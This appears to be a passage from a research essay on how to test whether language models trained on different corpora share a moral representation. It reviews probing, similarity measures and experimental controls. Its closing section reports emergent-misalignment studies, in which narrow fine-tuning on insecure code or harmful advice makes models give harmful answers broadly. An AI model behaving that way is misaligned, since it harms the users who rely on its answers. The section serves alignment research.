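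Anti-realists can accept convergence. On their view, agents who must live together may all learn to distinguish helping from exploiting, and to praise one and punish the other, without any fact making the praise correct.

Suppose that a model trained entirely on texts that praise robbery, and describe its results only as the robbers saw them, still represented robbery as wrong, and that researchers had ruled out leakage, valence and a mere record of the victims' losses as explanations. Training would not favor this representation, because the model improves its predictions by learning what the authors would say next. None of the theories of abstraction would explain it either, because each says only that a learner will find patterns that its data contain.

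## How to tell whether two models share a moral axis

To test whether two models share a moral axis, a researcher first looks for one inside each model and checks that it affects the model's predictions. If both models have such an axis, the researcher then checks whether the two axes put the same acts at the same end. At every stage, the researcher can easily miss real agreement or find spurious agreement.

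### Building matched situations

Researchers usually test models with pairs of short sentences that differ in one morally important detail, such as "she returned the wallet" and "she stole the wallet". Both sentences are about a wallet and have the same length and grammar, so a consistent difference between a model's activations for them probably comes from the detail that changed.

Good pairs need careful writing and screening. For *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, the researchers wrote pairs whose versions differ in at most three word fragments, and five annotators rated 242 of them without knowing the intended category. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators agreed on which version was better and on what kind of standard it involved. Of the 227 pairs kept, 80 were moral (comforting or mocking a crying child), 107 concerned other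 norms such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), and 40 involved no judgment of anyone's conduct. The non-moral pairs help show whether a direction responds to morality in particular or to anything that is better or worse.

Each pair should contrast a good act with a bad one, because virtue and vice don't always lie in opposite directions. Reblitz-Richardson's probes instead contrast a moral sentence with a neutral one. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compared the directions of virtues and vices in 23 models. Sanctity and degradation pointed in opposite directions in every model, but care and harm overlapped in 18. Sentences about nursing and cruelty might therefore both score high on a direction built only from sentences about care.

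### Extracting a direction

Suppose the researcher has 40 pairs, and so 80 situations. The simplest direction is the difference of means:

*d = m₊ − m₋*

Here *m₊* is the average activation for the 40 better versions and *m₋* is the average for the 40 worse ones. A new situation with activation *h* has position *h · d* along this direction.

A linear probe learns whichever weights best separate the two groups, so it can use small differences that averaging would miss. But *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany a concept. For example, if the bad versions mention the police more often, a probe may just detect those mentions.

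Probes also have far more adjustable numbers than their training data can constrain. Reblitz-Richardson's had 2,049, with only 64 training sentences for each moral category. Such a probe can separate almost any division of the training sentences, including a random one, so only its accuracy on new pairs counts. Even a probe that does well on new pairs may have an unreliable direction. To check for this, Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe on 200 random resamplings of its training pairs and counted the direction as stable if the retrained directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original.

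An axis should also order acts by degree, with murder further along than a white lie. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* tested whether models preserve such gradients. Across 23 models and ten categories, the correlation at the best layer averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. These correlations are modest, especially since picking the best layer raises them.

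### Checking that the direction affects behaviour

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher changes the activations while the model is running. If the model does use it, adding a positive multiple of *d* should make the model treat an act as better. In a model trained on chronicles, that might mean assigning a higher probability to thanks than to revenge in the next sentence. If *d* has length 1, replacing *h* with *h − (h · d)d* removes the direction, which should weaken the model's preference for the better version. The researcher also makes changes of the same size along random directions to measure how much any disturbance would affect the model's behavior.

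A direction can pass the causal test without being specifically moral. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* describes interventions on attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. The researchers chose ten heads per model for their effect on moral answers, then tested the models on ETHICS, a collection of short English scenarios with crowd workers' verdicts. Removing the ten heads took away 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. But the models relied on these heads just as much when judging prudence or manners. Moral and other norms also share a direction in these models, and adding it to the activations shifted even purely descriptive verdicts.

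### Why the directions cannot be compared directly

Once each model has a direction, the obvious next step is to calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

*cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)*

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It is useful for comparing directions within one model, such as those for care and fairness. It means almost nothing between separately trained models, because the 17th number in one model's activations has no connection with the 17th in the other's. Renumbering all 2,048 positions throughout a network, and moving the weights to match, would leave its predictions exactly the same.

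Ramidi and Scharp point out that this problem arises even between two runs of the same training algorithm on the same data. Each run starts from different random numbers, so the vector for "cat" points in a different direction, although its relations to the other vectors stay much the same. Two models with identical moral concepts could easily have a cosine of about 0.02 between their moral directions, which is the typical size for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. If the models' activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions, the cosine is undefined.

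### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty when comparing brains, whose cells don't correspond one to one. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the relations between items instead. The researcher gives the same situations to both models and calculates, within each model, how dissimilar every pair of activations is:

*D(i, j) = 1 − corr(hᵢ, hⱼ)*

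This produces one table of dissimilarities for each model. The RSA score is the rank correlation between the two tables:

*RSA = ρ(D₁, D₂)*

A high score means that pairs of situations far apart in one model also tend to be far apart in the other. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends using ranks because there is usually no reason to expect dissimilarities in two systems to rise in proportion.

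A researcher can also compare a model with an ideal table, in which two acts are close if both are good or both are bad, and far apart otherwise. This table contains only two values, so thousands of pairs tie. Nili and colleagues found that, with such ties, the common rank correlations give the oversimplified table too high a score. They recommend Kendall's τ_A, a rank correlation that is less prone to this.

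### Eighty situations and 3,160 similarities

Eighty situations form 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each situation appears in 79 of them. If they were independent, chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond ±0.035, so a researcher who wrongly assumed independence could report a correlation of 0.05 as highly significant.

The pairs aren't independent, because every situation belongs to 79 of them. If one sentence contains a rare word that gives it an odd activation, all 79 of its dissimilarities rise together. In the extreme case, where the dissimilarities reflect only how unusual each situation is, each table contains only 80 independent values. Chance would then produce correlations beyond ±0.22 about one time in twenty, so a correlation of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

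A permutation test handles this without any assumption about how strong the dependence is. The researcher shuffles the labels of the 80 situations in one model, so that "she returned the wallet" in the first model now corresponds to, say, "he mocked the child" in the second. Rows and columns of the table move together, which keeps all the dependence within it and destroys only the correspondence between the models. After *K* shuffles, the probability of a score this high by chance is:

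*p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)*

If 120 of 9,999 shuffles match or beat the real score, *p* is 121 / 10,000, or about 0.012. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a study of brain activity in sighted and blind people, uses 10,000 shuffles for the same purpose.

Free shuffling is still too lenient if the 80 situations come in 40 pairs. Almost any model will place the two wallet sentences close together, and shuffling breaks up that match between models along with any moral one. The real score could then beat every shuffle merely because both models group sentences by topic. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* warns that grouped items require restricted permutations. The researcher can keep each pair together and randomly swap its better and worse versions in one model. The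 shared topics remain in every shuffle, so the real score can stand out only if the two models represent the difference between the versions in similar ways.

### Kernel alignment, Procrustes mapping and their blind spot

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is another common measure. Let *X* and *Y* be tables with one row per situation, containing the two models' activations after subtracting each column's average. Linear CKA is:

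*CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)*

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is high when pairs of situations with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. Rotating either model's activation space does not change CKA.

Linear CKA's main weakness is that its scores are inflated when there are more dimensions than situations. In a very large space, 80 random vectors are all nearly perpendicular to one another, so each is similar only to itself. Two models whose activations are unrelated noise therefore have almost identical patterns of similarity between situations. If the noise is spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions, linear CKA is about 0.96. Real activations use fewer dimensions, so the inflation is smaller, but a raw score of 0.9 might still be no evidence that the models are alike. An "unbiased" version reduces the problem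 by ignoring each situation's similarity to itself.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a correction that works for any measure with a maximum of 1. If *τ* is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is *(observed − τ) / (1 − τ)*, or zero if that is negative. With *τ* at 0.965, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.14. Researchers who search for the best match between layers must repeat the search in every shuffle, because two 16-layer models have 256 pairs of layers, and the highest of 256 chance scores can be mistaken for a real match.

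Procrustes mapping looks for the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings one model's activations as close as possible to the other's:

*distance = minimum over Q of ‖X − YQ‖*

Dividing this distance by *‖Y‖* and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. Because *Q* can't stretch or bend the space, a good fit means the arrangements are alike. Both models' activations must have the same number of dimensions, so the researcher may have to reduce them first. Like CKA, the method also gives inflated scores for wide models.

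All these measures compare the whole arrangement of situations, and morality may be a small part of it. In a simple example, each model represents four acts (returning a wallet, stealing a wallet, nursing a patient and neglecting a patient) with two numbers per act, ±3 for the topic and ±1 for the moral verdict. Model A assigns +1 to returning the wallet and nursing the patient, and −1 to the other two acts. One comparison model reverses the verdicts on the wallet acts only, and another reverses all four.

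| Measure | Wallet verdict reversed | Both verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (ranks of straight-line distances) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Same nearest neighbour | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation of moral positions | 0.00 | −1.00 |

When the models disagree about the wallet, their moral positions are uncorrelated, but CKA is still nearly perfect because topic dominates the measure. When they disagree about everything, every whole-arrangement measure gives a perfect score, since reversing an axis leaves all the distances unchanged. A model trained on sermons and one trained on raiders' boasts could therefore have high RSA or CKA even if they were completely opposed morally.

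### Probe transfer

A more direct test is to train a probe in model A and apply it to model B. The researcher uses some situations to fit the map *Q*, then scores new situations from model B in model A's coordinates:

*score = w · (hQ) + b*

If the probe still separates good from bad, the models share more than a general resemblance. Its accuracy should be compared with the accuracy expected by chance, measured using a map fitted to shuffled situations.

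Whether transfer succeeds depends heavily on the situations used to fit the map. If none of them involves a good or bad act, the map may leave the moral axis undetermined, and transfer can fail even between models that agree. If some do, the map can flip a reversed axis, and transfer will succeed even between models that disagree completely. Fitting the map on one kind of act, such as theft, and testing it on another, such as betrayal, guards against memorised matches but not against a complete reversal.

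The researcher therefore has to find out separately which end of each axis is "good". One way is to push each model's activations along its axis and see whether its predictions shift towards thanks and trust or towards revenge and exile. If pushing the activations towards robbery makes one model predict honour and the other predict exile, the models don't share a moral axis, even if the probe transfers well.

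### Matching situations across languages and worlds

Every method so far gives both models the same situations, which is impossible if the models share no language or if one of them is an agent trained without text.

Translation, the natural solution for human languages, can settle the moral question in advance. If a society lets relatives freely take each other's food, someone translating "he stole his cousin's bread" into its language must choose between a word for a crime and a word for ordinary taking, and with either word the translator has already judged the act for the model.

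Matching situations by structure is safer. The experimenter first describes an event without moral words: one party takes a resource from another without the holder's knowledge or consent, and the holder ends up worse off. In the matched version, the holder has agreed. The experimenter then expresses both versions in the terms of each corpus. The resource might be a wallet in one corpus, grazing land in another, and heat from a neighbour's store in a world of sand creatures. For agents without text, the event might be a recorded sequence of moves.

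Before testing morality, the experimenter should check that each model understands the event, for example by asking it to predict who holds the heat afterwards. The experimenter should set the rule for discarding situations before anyone sees the moral results, because a rule set later could be chosen to favor a particular result.

Describing an act by its structure still involves a judgment about which features matter. Listing consent and loss assumes that they are important, but the people of Chuuk reportedly admired theft if it was done openly. The experimenter can reduce this bias by independently varying many features, including secrecy, kinship, rank and seemingly irrelevant ones such as the time of day, and then analyzing which of them each model's axis tracks.

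It may be possible to avoid matching concepts by hand. Each concept has a pattern of similarities to all the others, and a computer can search for the pairing that makes these patterns agree across two models. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched image and language models this way without any paired examples. Their method correctly matched up to 100% of the categories in a ten-category test, and a larger-scale version classified images with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

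For morality, this search is better as a supplement than as the main test. It selects the pairing with the highest similarity, so high similarity afterwards is partly a result of the selection. It could also pair rescue in one model with robbery in the other, if they occupy corresponding places on reversed axes.

### Human labels can create the agreement

Suppose annotators label the 80 acts as good or bad, and the researcher trains a probe on those labels in each model. The acts' positions on the two axes will correlate strongly because the researcher trained both probes to put the same 40 acts at the top. With 2,048 dimensions and only 80 acts, this would happen even if the labels were random.

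Testing the probes on new acts removes this trivial kind of agreement but leaves a subtler one. A model represents many distinctions, and a probe can find whichever one the labels define. For example, a model trained on raiders' chronicles has to represent whether victims lost their goods, because that helps to predict who comes looking for revenge. Modern labels would pick out this distinction, and the researcher might call it wrongness. The probe's success would show that modern people can recover their own category from the model, but not that the model groups acts that way when nobody supplies the category.

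*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that activations projected onto moral axes derived from short stories show the same separation as language that people had labelled. This is reasonable evidence that the models encode human moral concepts. But people supplied the categories on both sides of the comparison, so the result can't show that a learner would have arrived at them independently. Test sentences can also bring in modern ideas. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Reblitz-Richardson's from handwritten examples, and similar sentences could reintroduce a moral vocabulary that an experimenter had removed from the corpora.

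One partial remedy is to take the labels from the corpora. The researcher records which acts are followed by thanks or punishment in each corpus, builds each model's axis from its own corpus's labels, and compares the axes on acts that neither set of labels covers, where the labels don't guarantee agreement. The researcher can also compare the moral labels with many arbitrary sets of labels. If the moral distinction is natural to the model, its axis should account for more of the variation in the activations than an axis built from arbitrary labels does.

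### Methods that need no labels

Label-free methods use the model's own states or predictions to determine the categories. In the simplest method, the researcher takes the difference between the two activations in each matched pair and finds the line along which these differences are largest. The researcher needs to know which situations form a pair, but not which one is better.

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) works through the model's predictions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, designed it to find labels that fit together according to the model. For a set *D* of situations *xᵢ* with provisional labels *yᵢ*, the score is:

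*U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled situations) − I(D)*

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, *I(D)* counts logical contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between them. For 80 labels, the sum is about −8 if the model predicts each with probability 0.9 and about −55 if it can only guess. Identical labels for every situation would also be easy to predict, so the contradiction count has to rule them out, for instance by forbidding both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".

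The search typically starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks a situation, gives it the model's most probable label, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, so that it can recover from early mistakes.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral judgments in four models not trained as assistants. ICM's labels matched human ones at least 81% of the time on a sample of everyday judgments from Norm Bank. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% in the smallest Llama model and from 67% to 96% in a Mistral model. Accuracy in judging which of two outcomes was more pleasant rose much less, from 49% to 60% in the Mistral model.

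These results show that human moral categories are coherent to models trained on human text. But the circularity remains, because the prompts contain claims such as "What I did was clearly wrong", where the word "wrong" identifies the category for the model. Alizadeh and colleagues also measured success by agreement with human labels. This suited their purpose, but a test of re-emergence has to allow for a coherent answer that people wouldn't give.

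A more basic limitation is that a label-free method finds whatever distinction stands out most. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model didn't connect the sun with quality. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found the opposite failure, in which a method picks up an unwanted distinction. When they asked for the factual accuracy of politicians' statements, nearly every method they tried sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They didn't test ICM, but they did test a related method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. A moral test could fail in the same way by sorting acts by whether they are pleasant, or by whether they involve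 people or things.

Label-free methods may also need labels to decide which end of an axis is which. Canavan and colleagues chose the sign of their unsupervised probes by which one better matched the true answers. If two models might hold opposite values, a comparison has to establish the sign as well as the axis.

Despite these problems, one property of ICM suits divergent corpora. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains that methods of this type measure coherence against what the model learned in its original training, and improve accuracy only when that training was a good guide. This dependence on the original training is a concern for anyone who wants correct answers, but it can help show which distinctions a model learned from a particular corpus.

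A fairer version would run ICM separately on each model, with meaningless labels such as "red" and "blue" instead of moral words, and then compare the two labellings. Because the colours are interchangeable, the researcher would have to count an exact reversal as agreement, so two random labellings of 80 situations would match on about 54% of them on average, rather than 50%. The researcher would use human labels only afterwards, to help describe what the two labellings had in common. People would then no longer choose the axis, though they would still choose the situations and interpret the result.

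The main obstacle to using ICM is that it requires a model that can learn a category from examples in its prompt, which a small model trained from scratch on a few million words probably can't do. For such models, the differences between paired activations are a more realistic starting point.

### Controls

The most important alternative to rule out is that the shared axis represents valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) rather than morality. The test set therefore needs wrong acts that are pleasant, right acts that are unpleasant, and cases of good and bad luck that nobody caused.

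*Abstract register* is a less obvious confound. Moral writing uses many abstract words, such as "duty" and "honour", while neutral sentences tend to describe objects, so a direction that separates the two may reflect only how abstract the wording is. The good and bad versions should therefore be equally abstract, and the test should include abstract sentences with no moral content, perhaps about geometry or the opening hours of law courts.

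Word overlap can make it look as if a model has a moral concept, or as if two models agree about one. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, one set of internal features mostly detected the word "morally". Their average activation was 0.150 on moral prompts ending in that word, and it fell to 0.007 when the word was changed to "typically". Adding "morally" to neutral prompts raised the activation from 0.001 to 0.096. A useful check is to compare sentences that have the same words in a different order but call for different verdicts, such as "the nurse hid the medicine from the poisoner" and "the poisoner hid the medicine from the nurse".

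Training several models on the same corpus with different random seeds, or starting points, shows how closely they agree when only the seed differs. Models trained on different corpora can't reasonably be expected to agree more closely than that. Extra seeds don't add corpora, so ten models trained on each of two traditions still provide only one comparison between traditions.

*Untrained networks* provide the lower limit, which is the similarity due to the architecture and the test sentences alone. With both limits, the researcher can express the result on a common scale:

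*relative agreement = (different corpora − untrained) / (same corpus − untrained)*

If models trained on different corpora score 0.55, models trained on the same corpus score 0.75, and untrained models score 0.15, the relative agreement is (0.55 − 0.15) / (0.75 − 0.15), or 0.67.

The researcher should cut the larger corpus to the size of the smaller one and give both models the same amount of training, because a model trained on ten times as much text will usually have clearer concepts of every kind.

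Finally, the experiment needs a non-moral concept known to converge, such as the difference between living and non-living things. The researcher should extract and compare it using the same procedure and the same number of situations. Since this distinction is probably easier to learn than right versus wrong, the researcher should also use a harder one, such as deliberate versus accidental action.

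### Reading a null result

If the moral axes don't match, researchers can first check whether the control concept matches. If it doesn't, the models may be too small, the corpora too short or the measurement too noisy, and the result isn't evidence about moral concepts. If the control does match, they can then compare models trained on the same corpus. If those models' moral axes don't match either, the method can't reliably detect a moral axis in models of this kind.

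If the control concept converges across corpora, but the moral axis is consistent within each corpus and not between corpora, that would be good evidence that the models learned different moral distinctions. If one model has a stable moral axis and the other has none, the second model's corpus may never have described the relevant acts. A little further training on text that does describe them would help test whether that is the reason.

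Even then, failing to find a significant correlation doesn't show that there is none. If the moral positions of 80 situations correlate at 0.10, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.31, so moderate agreement is still possible. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* fixes in advance a range of differences too small to matter, and accepts "no meaningful difference" only if the whole interval falls inside it. If correlations below 0.2 counted as negligible, ruling out anything larger would require about 97 independent situations, even if the observed correlation were exactly zero. Matched pairs aren't fully independent, so the real number would be higher.

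## Moral directions in models trained on ordinary human text

Researchers have repeatedly found directions that correlate with moral content or moral judgment in models trained on ordinary human text. These findings can show what a model represents, and sometimes whether it uses the representation. They can't show why different models end up with similar representations, because the models' developers did not vary the moral content of the training text. Experiments with divergent corpora are meant to explain this similarity.

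### The moral direction in BERT

The best-known early example comes from BERT, a model trained mostly on English books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?". They averaged the model's activations over several phrasings of each question, then used principal component analysis to find the line along which these averages varied most. Acts that people approve of fell towards one end of the line and acts they condemn towards the other, with "kill people" at the condemned extreme.

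Positions on this line also correlated with human judgments of phrases that were not used to find it. In some of these phrases, context changes whether a word describes something harmful, as when "kill" becomes harmless in "kill time". But the model scored having a gun as bad in every context the researchers tried, including self-defence.

The line accounted for 25.64% of the variation among the questions. In an older sentence encoder, the figure was 12.11% and no single direction stood out. Principal component analysis uses no labels, but the researchers had chosen good, bad and neutral verbs based on scores from an earlier system called the Moral Choice Machine. That choice partly substituted for labels, because it made the largest difference among the verbs more likely to be a moral one.

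Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to steer another model, GPT-2, away from toxic text. BERT scored the words that GPT-2 might write, so this result doesn't show that GPT-2 had a matching direction.

They warned that BERT may mainly reflect 21st-century English-speaking cultures. Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, found signs of a similar limitation in newer models. In each of 12 models, they fitted a direction to the scenarios in ETHICS, whose verdicts come from people in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. They then asked the models about customs from 75 countries without naming the country. For example, they asked whether a guest should present flowers with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon.

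The assistant version of LLaMA-2 13B leaned more towards rejecting an acceptable custom the closer the custom lay to the "wrong" end of the direction (correlation about 0.55). Ramezani and Xu found similar patterns in the other models except Gemma-2. The shared-text explanation predicts this result if most of the training text records Western judgments. However, Western annotators also supplied the labels for the direction, so the direction would probably have favoured Western norms even in a model trained on a more balanced corpus.

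### What six kinds of moral content share

According to Moral Foundations Theory in psychology, moral judgment draws on several partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of these six foundations in OLMo-2 1B and compared the probes' directions. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.26. It would have been close to 1 if the probes had all found a single "this is about morality" direction, and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common.

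For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson used the same method to build six non-moral probes for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was only 0.013, although each probe reached perfect accuracy at its best layer. The moral probes therefore share something that an arbitrary set of accurate probes does not.

The shared part is fairly small. When six directions have an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, a single common line accounts for about (1 + 5 × 0.26) / 6, or 38%, of their variation. For six perpendicular directions, the figure would be 17%. Most of what distinguishes each foundation from neutral text is therefore specific to that foundation.

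The average cosine also depends heavily on the neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six kinds of non-moral content with the same 40 neutral statements, the average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure, because every direction included the contrast with those 40 statements. A researcher who used one neutral set for everything could easily mistake this increase for evidence of a common moral concept. The moral probes avoid this problem because each moral sentence has its own neutral counterpart.

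A more serious concern is that the shared part may reflect emotional charge rather than morality, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are usually more emotional than their neutral counterparts. The non-moral set can't rule this out because only one of its six concepts, sentiment, is emotional. The revised paper describes a control that would help, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral ones, but Reblitz-Richardson did not run it. Even if emotion were ruled out, the shared part would not be a moral axis from bad to good, because these probes contrast moral sentences with neutral ones.

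The model acquired the shared part from text. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the measurement on 37 versions of the model saved during early training. With random weights, the average cosine was 0.06 and the probes performed at chance. After 5,000 training steps, the cosine was 0.34 and probe accuracy was 97%. The cosine then declined slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000, as the foundations became more distinct.

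Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that the foundations form two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups together. This division did not appear in the model, but the test could hardly have detected it. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would arise by chance one time in ten. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups.

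Two further results suggest that the foundations are partly the researcher's categories rather than the model's. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the moral sentences by their activations in the larger OLMo-2 7B, without using the foundation labels, the groups barely matched the foundations, with a best match of 0.032 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the same model, directions built from 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and tested had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the original directions for the same foundations. These cosines are above chance, and estimates from five scenarios per foundation are noisy, but a "care" direction that changes this much with the choice of sentences is a poor basis for comparing models.

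Cosines between the foundations were similar in OLMo-2 7B and in OLMoE, which has a different design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. So the pattern doesn't depend on one size or design. But the same institute trained all three models on comparable corpora, so the shared-text explanation would also lead us to expect them to agree.

### Differences between model families

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examines models from a wider range of developers, covering seven base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and the assistant version of each. For each of five moral foundations, the researchers computed a direction as the difference of means between scenarios that violated the foundation and a comparison set. They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

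All five foundations were detectable in all seven base models, but some only faintly. At the best layer, the separation between posts about a foundation and posts about ordinary social norms ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Authority was generally the easiest foundation to detect and loyalty the hardest. Pushing activations along a foundation's direction also changed answers to a moral questionnaire, roughly in proportion to the size of the push, in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

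The model families differed more in how assistant training changed these directions. It strengthened care in Llama-3.1 8B and sanctity in Mistral 7B, but weakened all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. In the Llama models examined in more detail, the internal features that best matched the foundations were concentrated in the middle layers. These features were strongest in the early and late layers of the assistant version of Qwen2.5 7B, and near the end of the larger Qwen3 model.

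Two models can represent the same thing at different depths, so these differences don't show that the families have different moral concepts. They do suggest comparing models before assistant training, because that training could hide agreement or create it. Researchers who compare two base models at a single layer could also find opposite moral directions in models that mostly agree. In the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, posts about a foundation scored lower than posts about social norms at about a third of the layers, the reverse of what the direction should show. Assistant training reduced this to 4% of layers.

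The researchers used the same scenarios for every model and did not map one model's directions onto another's. Psychologists wrote some of the scenarios, and a language model generated the rest, which people checked. The result shows that people can recover five of their own moral categories from models by several developers, but not that the models arrange those categories in the same way or would have learned them from different text.

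### Moral content, other norms or the word "morally"

A component that changes a model's moral answers might respond to moral content, to any judgment about conduct, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* tested these possibilities in 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The researchers removed the ten attention heads in each model that had seemed most specific to moral answers, and also measured how much of the combined effect of all heads came from these ten. The share was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was 0.90. The heads were therefore not specific to morality, and they didn't depend on the cue word.

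The researchers wrote pairs in which nobody does anything right or wrong but something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair. Without the cue word, the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect for these pairs as for judgments of conduct. Their share was about a fifth lower for pairs about things, such as the taste of ripe or unripe strawberries. So the heads seem to respond largely to whether something is good or bad in a person's life, which is close to a generic good-or-bad signal.

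Results for individual neurons, the units inside each layer, were similar. In the later layers of every model, the neurons whose activity shifted when an act became morally unacceptable also shifted when it broke another kind of norm, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.94. A smaller group seemed more specific to morality. In four Llama models, replacing the output of 25 neurons per layer with its average weakened the models' preference for the morally better act by 5 to 9% and left other judgments almost unchanged.

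To find out whether these neurons responded to morality or only to subject matter, the researchers wrote 23 pairs of situations that differ in who bears the consequences. In one situation, a driver sets off without fastening a child's seatbelt, which is a moral failing. In the other, the driver leaves their own unfastened, which is merely imprudent. Disabling the neurons weakened both judgments by nearly the same amount, so the neurons seem to respond more to the danger in the car than to the wrong done to someone else.

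The models still distinguish moral questions from other questions. When the researchers had them complete "is a matter of" after each phrase, the completions agreed with the human annotators on the kind of standard 81 to 92% of the time. A classifier trained on the models' activations identified the moral member of a twin pair in 90% of cases. But this distinction had only a small effect on the models' verdicts. Removing the direction for moral words reduced the preference for the morally better act by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

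A direction built from good and bad acts had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94 with directions built from non-moral pairs in the same model, such as sensible and foolish or polite and rude. This overlap makes a shared moral axis harder to identify. If two models trained on divergent corpora shared such a direction, the most likely explanation would be that both distinguish good from bad in general. A claim about morality would also require the models to agree on a narrower distinction, such as that between endangering a child and endangering oneself.

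### Emergent misalignment

Some evidence for a very general good-or-bad direction comes from models that researchers have deliberately made worse. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident after training models to write code with security flaws. Later researchers produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Another researcher produced it merely by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

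A single direction could explain why the harm spreads. If a model represents many kinds of bad behaviour along one line, the easiest way to learn to give bad medical advice may be to shift everything along that line. Researchers usually look for such a direction by taking the difference of means between an adapted model's harmful and acceptable answers. Soligo and colleagues (2025) did this for models adapted to different harmful datasets. The directions were nearly parallel, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines mostly above 0.8.

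Li and colleagues doubted that this result would hold for other kinds of data, because Soligo and colleagues' main datasets all consisted of people asking for and receiving advice. They added models trained on insecure code and rewrote existing datasets as code without changing the content. In the code version of the tastes dataset, for example, the model writes a function that returns its favourite kind of music. They compared the directions within each of two starting models, Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B.

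| Starting model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

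The direction from the medical data was much closer to the direction from chat about unpopular tastes than to the direction from the same medical content written as code. The format of the examples therefore strongly affects the direction, and much of the earlier agreement may have come from the datasets' shared conversational format.

An intervention also suggested that there was no common direction for bad behaviour. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Removing random directions as well would show how much of the increase came from disturbing the model. Still, removing a common direction for bad behaviour should not have made the model worse.

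Li and colleagues also found that the misbehaviour is less general than it first appeared. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the harmful training examples in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the adapted model's answers tended to be less harmful the further a prompt was from those examples, with an average correlation of −0.73. When they instead told an unadapted model to act evil, they found no consistent pattern of this kind. Adaptation therefore seems to spread harmful behaviour from the training examples most strongly to similar prompts, rather than give the whole model an evil character.

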